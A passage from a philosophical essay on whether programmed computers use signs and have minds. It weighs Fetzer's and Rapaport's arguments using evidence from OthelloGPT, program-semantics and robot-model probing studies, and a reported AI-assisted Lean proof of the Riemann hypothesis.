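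They don't claim that grounded states amount to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks how much their result then matters. It matters quite a lot for the dispute with Fetzer, because it would supply the missing side of his diagram, though not a user who takes the sign as a sign. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, points out that engineers also tune the simple controllers that hold a temperature or a speed steady, and keep the settings that work. If those controllers have grounded states too, grounding is a much smaller achievement than having a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

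### A network that plays Othello

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that in narrow domains predicting text can be enough by itself to connect symbols to their objects. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can often predict better by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main evidence is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

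In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" doesn't directly show who holds each square. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small language model to predict the next move. The model received the squares' names as arbitrary tokens, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, only about 0.01 per cent of its predictions were illegal. When the training data excluded all games that opened with one of the four possible first moves, the model still made almost no illegal predictions in those games, so it wasn't simply recalling games it had seen.

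The researchers trained *probes* to test whether the network kept track of the board. Probes are small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares. Similar probes on a network with random connections misclassified about a quarter of them, so training had put information about the board into the network.

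So far this is only a correlation that an observer can use, like the one between tree rings and rainfall. In the more important second half of the experiment, the researchers changed the internal activity in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, and left the list of moves alone. They had to repeat the change at successive layers, because later layers also draw on activity from earlier moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples of them.

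*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment to illustrate the result. A bird overhears you playing Othello and starts to call out moves, which are nearly always legal. Where it sits, you find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that shows the exact state of your game. If you swapped a seed and the bird then called a move that fitted the new arrangement, you would conclude that it was using the seeds to keep track of the game. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) likewise conclude that the network's internal board has a causal role in its predictions.

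The first study looked for black, white and empty squares with linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, and got poor results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) later showed that linear probes work very well if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. These categories suit the network's task because the rules are the same for whichever player is to move. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" by simple vector arithmetic also changed the network's predictions to match. This is some evidence against the suspicion that observers read the board into the network, because the categories they found were not the ones they had expected.

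*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a series of studies supports a two-step account, in which the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. In 2024, however, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network updates its board using many small rules of thumb, each for its own part of the board, rather than one general procedure. This method would be clumsy, but the result could still be a record of the board.

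A deeper criticism came in 2025 from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave trained networks a few examples of a new task and looked at how they generalised. Othello networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The researchers also took a network that had learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately and trained it further to predict the forces on them. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense. These results suggest that the states such networks rely on are tailored to the next prediction. They don't contradict the experiments in which altering the board altered the moves, because a network could compute the whole board on the way to its answer and still carry over to a new task mostly the information most closely tied to that answer.

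I would therefore put the internal board somewhere between the two possibilities. The network uses it as a stand-in for the position, whereas a tree makes no such use of its rings. But no physical board existed, and the network had access to the game only through the list of moves. It could detect errors in its next prediction but could never check its board against the game itself.

### Programs for a robot on a grid

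Bender and Koller also applied their argument to computer code, saying that a model trained on Java programs alone, with no sample inputs or outputs, couldn't learn what the programs do. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT tested a similar claim in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). Their programs steer a robot around a grid with instructions like "move" and "turn left". Each training example gave several pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model learned to predict the next token and eventually wrote correct programs for 92.4 per cent of new tasks.

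The training text never showed the intermediate grids, such as the grid after the first instruction. Jin and Rinard trained a probe to read these intermediate states, such as which way the robot was facing, from the model's internal activity. The probe became more accurate as the model got better at writing programs.

This result might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stored only the instructions so far, a capable probe could still learn what "turn left" does and work out where the robot is facing, so the meaning would be in the probe. To check, Jin and Rinard invented a second language with the same instructions but different meanings, as if "turn left" meant turning right. They trained a new probe to read the second language's intermediate states from the same model. If the probes were working out the meanings, the new one should have done as well as the old one,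 because it had the same stored instructions and an equally easy set of meanings to learn. It did clearly worse. The model's activity therefore matches what the instructions actually do better than it matches the invented meanings.

The control elegantly answers a doubt that applies to probes in general, but it doesn't show that the model uses the states. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings that the probe had to learn, but not the model's own record of the robot. To test that, someone would have to change the record, for example from east to north, and see whether the model's next instructions change to match. Until someone does this and they do change, the result establishes only that something in the model correlates with the robot's state. It also doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since the examples included inputs and outputs.

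### Images and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models don't solve the grounding problem just by taking in images. CLIP, an early example, learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and they doubt that this training gives its states any function beyond matching the two. In other systems, engineers attach a camera's output to an already trained language model, which leaves the model's grounding unchanged.

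This criticism of CLIP may be too harsh. A caption is usually paired with a picture because it correctly describes what the picture shows, so the matching task rewards states that track dogs about as directly as a judge's preference for true answers does. But, as with the wolves and the snow, a state could help CLIP match captions to pictures by tracking the leads and lawns that usually appear with dogs. Successful matching by itself shows only that an observer can correlate the state with dogs, and that training could plausibly have selected it for tracking them.

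Giving a language model a robot body doesn't guarantee that its words are connected to their objects either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request like "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller makes a robot carry them out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body does nothing to ground the model.

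They contrast this with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent explored the room, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it succeeded. To succeed, the agent needed some state that linked the new word with the object, wherever the object now was. This is good evidence that some state works as a sign for the agent, at least for things in the virtual room, although success alone doesn't show which state it is.

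The current equivalents are vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, and say that training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. In 2025, Hong Lu and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of OpenVLA, an open model, and could read off the properties and relations of objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy at most layers. This is again a correlation, since they didn't alter the states. In another 2025 study, Bear Häon and colleagues found internal directions in OpenVLA and a π model that were associated with ideas such as "fast" and "up". Strengthening these directions changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm.

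So the machine uses those directions, but it is less certain that they stand for anything. A state that makes an arm go up may be a command, like the signal from a lift button, and a command needn't describe how things are. A state that tracked the cup's location would be better evidence of representation. If researchers altered it, the arm should reach for the wrong place, and the robot should change the state back when its fingers closed on nothing.

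### Turning over a disc

A similar experiment could settle much of what the Othello results leave open. A robot would play on a real board, hear each move announced, and aim its own camera. Researchers would first find its internal record of the squares. Then, while the camera points elsewhere, the opponent would announce a move and secretly turn over one extra disc. The record should then match the announcements but not the board. If it is a record of the board, it will change to match the disc when the robot looks back, and the robot's next move will depend on that change. If it is only a summary of the announcements, it will stay the same.

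The researchers would then alter the record and leave the board alone. A robot that uses the record as a sign of the board should first choose a move that fits the altered record. Random changes of the same size, made as a control, should have no such orderly effect. When the robot sees that the board looks different, it should check and restore the record without help. It should also rely on the same record for tasks outside its training, such as counting its discs or setting up the position again after someone knocks the table. This last test would meet the objection that Vafa and colleagues raised.

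If altering the record doesn't change the robot's moves, researchers can correlate the record with the board, but the robot doesn't use it. If altering the record changes the moves but the robot never corrects the record by looking at the board, the record stands in for the list of moves. If the robot uses the record, tests it against the board and corrects it, the record stands for the board in every way that we could check in an animal, and Fetzer would have to say what else a sign needs.

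Rapaport, as an internalist, could accurately describe the last result as one set of internal marks correcting another. But the same description fits a person who glances back at the board, and in both cases the disc caused the correction. No refinement of the experiment would distinguish the robot from a chance duplicate with no history of training, which would pass every part on its first day. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on history would therefore also have to ask how the robot acquired its record.

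## What follows for strong AI

Suppose a robot passed every part of the Othello test, and everyone agreed that its record stood for the board to the robot itself. This would show that it has a mind, but only if using signs is enough for having one. If instead no computer could ever use a sign, that would refute strong AI only if having a mind requires using signs. Fetzer accepts both conditions because he defines a mind as a semiotic system, but one can reject either.

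### Minds without signs, and signs without minds

The example of headaches has already cast some doubt on the claim that every mind uses signs. A creature that felt only a dull ache, and didn't take it as a sign of anything, would still seem to have a mind, though a very limited one. Fetzer could narrow his premise to say that anything that *understands* is a semiotic system. This wouldn't rule out a computer that only ached, but it would still apply to strong AI's claim that computers can understand stories, because understanding a story involves taking its words to stand for something.

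The converse, that anything that uses signs has a mind, is harder to defend. Konderak reports that researchers have widened the class of semiotic systems from human minds to animals and even plants. By Fetzer's definition, a plant that used signs would have a mind. Konderak also thinks changes in behaviour are not enough to show that something is a sign for a system, and would look for changes in its internal structure as well. Bacteria show both. As *E. coli* swims, it chemically alters its receptors, which lets it compare its surroundings with those of a few seconds ago and change direction if they are getting worse. A toy robot could store its last light reading, compare it with the current one, and turn if the light was getting weaker. Anyone who credits the bacterium with a mind because of how it handles its signals should credit the toy with one too.

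If we define "mind" loosely enough to include the toy, then some computers have minds, but this falls well short of strong AI because the toy doesn't understand stories. Proving that computers use signs leaves strong AI undecided if a mind requires more than the use of signs. Aguilera prefers a strict definition, and criticises those who credit insects with minds mainly because insects can compute. Defenders of strong AI could compromise on Whobrey's "mild AI", which allows a machine some kind of mentality, but they would have to stop claiming that the machine understands as people do.

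Consciousness raises a similar problem. Someone who thinks a mind must feel something can accept that a driverless car reads traffic lights and still deny that it has a mind. Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, traces this doubt to Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a brain as large as a mill and seeing parts pushing one another but no perceptions. Miłkowski replies that this would count against any mechanical explanation of consciousness, not just a computational one. He is right, so the mill gives no reason to prefer brains to computers. But it also shows how little a theory of signs explains about feeling. If computers turned out to be semiotic systems, that would support the claim that they understand things much more than the claim that they are conscious.

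### Thoughts that solve nothing

Fetzer has two further arguments that do not depend on what a computer's marks stand for, so they would still matter if he lost the argument about signs. The first is about the "dynamic difference" between minds and computers. As Rapaport quotes it, with some changes of wording here, it goes:

1. Programs, which are causal models of algorithms, govern computers.
2. Algorithms are effective procedures that reach definite solutions to problems in a finite number of steps.
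3. Most human thought processes, including dreams, daydreams and ordinary thinking, are not procedures of this kind.
4. So programs do not govern most human thought processes.
5. So minds are not computers.

Long division is an algorithm in this sense because it has a problem to solve and ends with the answer. A daydream about last summer has no problem to solve and could stop anywhere. Setzer reports that Fetzer counts perception as another kind of non-computational thought, because it is fallible.

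Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't refute strong AI, which says that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not that human minds are computers. The argument also applies only to "most" thinking. Fetzer grants that carrying out mental algorithms is one special kind of thinking, so the argument gives no reason to deny that a machine could do at least that kind.

Rapaport objects to Fetzer's description of what computers do. A cash machine should keep running until somebody turns it off, and a chess program can work as designed and still choose a bad move. He therefore prefers to speak of "procedures", which need not halt or give correct answers. If algorithms must end in correct solutions, many computers are not running algorithms, and Fetzer's first premise is false. If they need not, his second premise is false, and daydreams and fallible perception are not so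 different from what computers do.

Rapaport's procedures also include interactive programs. A simple Turing machine has its whole input at the start, but an airline's booking system receives new requests as it runs, some of which depend on its earlier answers. In a paper on computational models of the mind, Petters and Jung (2024) similarly argue that a Turing machine does not capture every property of computation that matters. They say that programming languages can all compute the same functions without necessarily being equivalent. Including interactive programs makes Rapaport's position more plausible but less helpful to strong AI, because the more a system's behaviour depends on its exchanges with the world, the less its program alone explains that behaviour.

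He replies to the third premise that an algorithm can produce a dream even if the dream is not itself an algorithm. A program can drive a plotter that draws a continuous line in ink, although the line is not a program or a string of 0s and 1s. Rapaport argues similarly in his 1998 paper that a recipe calling for a pinch of salt is not an algorithm, but a robot could still make the dinner by running one.

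Rapaport admits that nobody knows exactly what dreams are. He supposes that they occur when the brain interprets random neural firings during sleep as if things outside had caused them. If the brain's ordinary interpretation of firings is computable, its interpretation of these would be too. For daydreams, he suggests a network in which activity spreads from each idea to those linked with it, so that the smell of coffee might lead to Brazil and then to football without solving any problem. Rapaport has not shown that either hypothesis is true. But to establish his claim that dreams are not computational, Fetzer has to show that no such explanation could work.

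Fetzer might appeal to chance instead. In his chapter in Floridi's guide, he discusses the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that thinking is a quantum process. As Fetzer understands them, algorithms give one output for each input. An atom of polonium-218 has an even chance of decaying within about three minutes, and nothing about its present state determines whether it will. If thinking is like this, the same mental state could lead to different thoughts, so thinking would not be a function. However, an engineer could connect a computer to a detector beside some polonium and use the decays to choose between two continuations of a story, so although chance may distinguish people from a textbook algorithm, it doesn't distinguish them from every machine that runs a program.

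### Computable but not computed

Rapaport accepts that brains might not compute. A computer can use Kepler's laws to calculate where Mars will be next year, but Mars itself doesn't calculate anything. Thinking might likewise be computable even if brains don't compute it. Piccinini has argued that neurons' electrical spikes do not form strings of digits, so neurons do not perform digital computation. Rapaport can agree, because a different device might still compute the functions that the neurons carry out. He therefore thinks computationalism should be the thesis that thinking is *computable*, meaning that there are algorithms that would produce it.

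Rapaport then infers that anything that ran these algorithms would think. He compares thinking to flight, which people first saw in birds but which aeroplanes achieve in another way. But a computer that calculates the orbit of Mars is not in orbit, which suggests the opposite conclusion. An aeroplane counts as flying because it stays up in the air. We have to know what thinking is before we can tell whether a computer that calculates what a thinker would say next is more like the aeroplane or the computer that calculates an orbit. Rapaport needs the further premise that a process counts as thinking because of the function it computes, not because of how a brain carries out that function. He more or less assumes this in 1998, when he describes cognition as a function from inputs to outputs.

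Other people hold nearly the reverse of Rapaport's view, that brains compute but computing may not be enough for understanding. Searle observed in 1990 that many of those who agree that a program is not enough for a mind still think mental processes are computational. Miłkowski's position leaves room for this. He argues that the brain is a computer, but not a *mere* computer, and that this could be true even if Searle is right that computers have no semantics. Only Rapaport's view, that computing is enough for understanding even if brains do not compute, supports strong AI. Neuroscientists could therefore settle whether the brain is a computer without settling whether strong AI is true.

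### Emotions and histories

The other argument is about an "affective difference":

1. Programs, which are causal models of algorithms, govern computers.
2. Algorithms are effective decisions, and emotions, attitudes and histories do not affect them.
3. Variables that do not affect computers do affect how one thought leads to another.
4. So the processes that control thought are fundamentally different from those that control computers.
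5. So minds are not computers.

Fetzer connects this with his theory of meaning. What "terrier" means to a person depends on which terriers they have met and on the emotions and attitudes that resulted. A terrier breeder and someone once bitten by a terrier may therefore mean different things by the word, even if they would define it the same way.

The second premise is true of an algorithm as a text but not of what happens when a computer runs it. The rules for long division stay the same whatever mood the person applying them is in. But if two people install the same spam filter and train it on different messages, a month later one copy may block a newsletter that the other lets through, because the copies have different histories. Rapaport's example is his group's vocabulary program, which relies on prior beliefs that can include attitudes and emotions.

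Emotions are a harder case than histories. Rapaport cites computational models of emotion by Herbert Simon, Aaron Sloman, Rosalind Picard and Paul Thagard, and says that Fetzer has to show why they fail. Suppose a robot has a variable called "fear". Its value rises when something large approaches quickly, and a high value makes the robot drop its other tasks and look for a way out. The variable does for the robot much of what fear does for a rabbit. Fetzer could object that the robot isn't really afraid. If he means that it feels nothing, he is relying on a view of consciousness that his definition doesn't support, since it mentions only the use of signs. If he means that the approaching object is not a threat *to the robot*, he is returning to the argument about signs.

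It's also unclear why a mind has to have emotions. Miłkowski notes that many objections have the form "People do X, computers never will, so artificial intelligence is impossible". These objections work only if an artificial intelligence would have to do X. For years people made this objection about winning at chess, and then computers did it. Having emotions is a better candidate for X, but a being that reasoned, remembered and planned without them would still have a mind. The affective argument shows at most that this mind would be unlike ours.

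### Simulating, replicating and emulating

Fetzer's last argument is about computers that behave as people do. It uses three terms, which we can illustrate with a pupil who multiplies 14 by 12 on paper:

| Fetzer's term | What the two systems share | What might stand in this relation to the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the same outputs for the same inputs | a printed multiplication table |
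| Replication | also the same or similar processes | a program that multiplies digit by digit and carries |
| Emulation | also the same kind of material | another pupil who uses the same method |

In Fetzer's terms, strong AI needs replication. Simulation would be too weak. He thinks the Chinese room shows this, since a man with a look-up table could give the same answers as a Chinese speaker. Emulation, which for Fetzer requires the same material, would be too strong, because strong AI says that the material doesn't matter. Computer scientists use "emulation" without that requirement.

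Rapaport asks how similar two processes have to be for one system to replicate another. There is no obvious answer, because the similarity depends on the level of description. Many programs multiply the way a pupil does if the process is described as "multiply the units, carry the ten, multiply the tens", but no ordinary program does if it is described neuron by neuron. Anyone asking whether a machine replicates understanding first has to say which level of description matters for understanding.

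Fetzer argues that programmers can bring computers closer and closer to human performance without turning them into thinking things, because the static, dynamic and affective differences prevent computers from thinking. This argument takes those differences as a premise, so it is not really a separate one. If the dynamic and affective arguments fail, it depends entirely on the static argument that a computer's marks stand for nothing to the computer.

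Rapaport argues that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. He accepts the point, often made by critics of AI, that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, except perhaps a simulated person in the same program. But a photocopy of a letter can be read as well as the original, and people who bank online pay real bills. The linguist William Woods remarked that nothing gets wet when a meteorologist simulates the weather, but that "computers really do parse sentences". Similarly, a computer that simulates adding 2 and 3 really adds them and gets 5. Rapaport concludes that simulated reasoning is reasoning, and that simulated cognition in general is cognition.

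Rapaport is right about sums and documents, but "reasoning" can mean either an argument on a page or the activity of working it out. A book that listed a valid argument for every question in an exam would simulate a good student in Fetzer's sense, but its author, not the book, would have done the reasoning. Rapaport's conclusion is therefore plausible only for replication, where the machine goes through the steps itself.

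That may be enough for reasoning, but extending it to all cognition takes another step. Rapaport quotes the psychologist Shimon Edelman, who says that a simulation of the relevant computations would be a functional replica of the mind "if the mind is a computational entity". Critics of strong AI deny that the mind is only a computational entity. They can accept that a machine really adds and parses sentences, and still think that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating rain doesn't make anything wet.

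### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Proving it took much harder reasoning than adding 2 and 3. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

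The result is a proof whatever we think of Claude, just as 2 and 3 make 5 whoever adds them. Claude could not have looked it up in a table, the way the man does in Fetzer's version of the Chinese room, because nobody had a proof to put in one. Since Claude was not reproducing an answer that a mathematician had already given, "simulation", in the sense of giving the same outputs as a person, is a poor description of what it did.

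The proof also counts against the dynamic argument. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Neither a person nor a machine searching for a proof of a hard conjecture therefore has a general guarantee that the search will end. Checking the finished proof in Lean is close to what Fetzer means by an algorithm, since the checker goes through the file and accepts or rejects it. But digital computers also carried out much of the search that found the proof, and that search was not a procedure guaranteed to produce a solution.

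Even so, Fetzer would not have to change his mind about machines, because he already allows that their performance can improve without limit. On his view, Claude's marks could be in exactly the right order without standing for anything to Claude, and it is Alpöge and other readers who take them to be about prime numbers. For example, the proof checker Lean verified all 17 million lines, and few people would say that it understands what a prime number is. If a program can check a proof without understanding it, Fetzer can ask why a program couldn't also find one without understanding it, and a longer or more difficult proof would not answer that question.

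But mathematics is also where Fetzer will find it hardest to say what the machine lacks. Prime numbers don't cause anything or look like anything, so the word "prime" can't be an index or an icon of them. By his own theory, it must be a symbol, connected to its object by its users' habits. A mathematician's habits with "prime" include dividing, testing examples, drawing conclusions from claims about primes, and noticing when those claims are too strong. A system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis presumably has many of the same dispositions. Fetzer could answer that human arithmetic began with counting apples and fingers, while Claude learned mostly from texts. That difference in history is real, but he would have to explain why it matters so much for a subject as remote from counting apples as the Riemann hypothesis.

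Some critics think mathematics shows that minds are not machines. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system of a certain kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas argued that people can see that such a statement is true, even though a machine working within the system cannot prove it. The Riemann proof doesn't refute Lucas, because it is a proof *within* a formal system. Miłkowski gives a better reply. He points out that the argument works only if human mathematical understanding is free of contradiction. People can't prove that it is, and they often contradict themselves without noticing. Fetzer doesn't rely on Gödel's results. He thinks they have only slight relevance to cognition,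 since reasoning is just one kind of thinking.

### What a defender of strong AI can say

A defender of strong AI could start answering Fetzer's main argument by denying that minds have to be semiotic systems. The example of the aching creature makes this defensible, but it doesn't explain how a computer could understand a story about a hamburger if none of the computer's words stands for anything to it. The defender could reply that understanding is only the ability to respond well, regardless of what the words stand for. They would then have to accept that a good enough look-up table understands Chinese, or add a requirement about how the system produces its responses.

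A second reply is that programmed computers are semiotic systems. Rapaport gives three arguments for this. The one that applies to every computer also applies to pocket calculators, so it is weak evidence about minds. The other two depend on how the machine is organised and on what it does with its marks. They are better evidence of understanding, but they support strong AI only if the program is responsible for the meaning. Rapaport meets this condition by placing meaning inside the machine. That leaves him without an answer to Newman's objection, because internal structure alone doesn't determine what the marks are about.

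The defender could also claim that the mind is the running process rather than the program. Rapaport thinks of a mind as a virtual machine, like a Game Boy that exists only as a process on a phone. A brain could run one such machine and a computer another. This change concedes almost nothing, since nobody thought that a program stored on a disk was thinking. It helps against Searle because the process is distinct from the man in the room, as the systems reply also holds. But it doesn't answer Fetzer, who was already talking about running computers.

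Moving the claim to an *embodied* system answers Searle better. As in the robot reply, sensors, limbs and a history of using them can connect marks with hamburgers and traffic lights. But strong AI, as Searle defined it, is the claim that the program is enough. Suppose two robots leave the factory with the same program, and one then spends ten years driving in traffic. If only the experienced robot understands red lights, the original program was not enough. The defender could count everything the robot has learned as part of its program, but then a copy of that program running in a box without sensors would have to understand red lights too. If the defender accepts this, the body matters only as a way of acquiring the program. Otherwise, the defender must give up strong AI in Searle's sense, although some computers might still have minds.

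Rapaport retreats to the claim that thought is computable, which protects computationalism from the dynamic argument and from any discovery that brains don't compute. But the weather may be computable too, and a supporter of *weak* AI could agree that every process of thought is computable, because that would make computers excellent tools for studying the mind. The claim supports strong AI only with the added premise that whatever computes these processes also thinks, which Searle and Fetzer deny.

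The remaining reply is that brains, like computers, respond only to the physical features of their inputs. A neuron fires when the chemical signals that reach it change its voltage enough. It responds the same way whether those signals began with a red light or a surgeon's electrode, and surgeons can make patients see flashes of light by stimulating the visual part of the brain. Traffic rules affect Bob's neurons only through physical effects like these. If marks can't stand for anything to a system that responds only to their physical features, then nothing stands for anything to Bob. But red lights do mean something to him, so Fetzer can't conclude that a computer's marks mean nothing to it just because it responds only to their form.

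This is a strong objection to the static argument. The comparison doesn't establish Rapaport's bolder conclusion, that meaning in people is a matter of relations among neuron firings, and therefore of syntax in his wide sense. Bob's neurons may carry meaning because of his years of dealing with traffic, or because of something about living brains that Searle has not managed to specify. The comparison is also between two physical things, a brain and a computer, whereas according to strong AI, understanding comes from the program alone. So the comparison removes a reason for thinking that computers can't understand, but it doesn't give a reason for thinking that any of them do. To give one, a defender of strong AI would have to explain what makes neuron firings mean something to a person, and show that running the right program provides it too.
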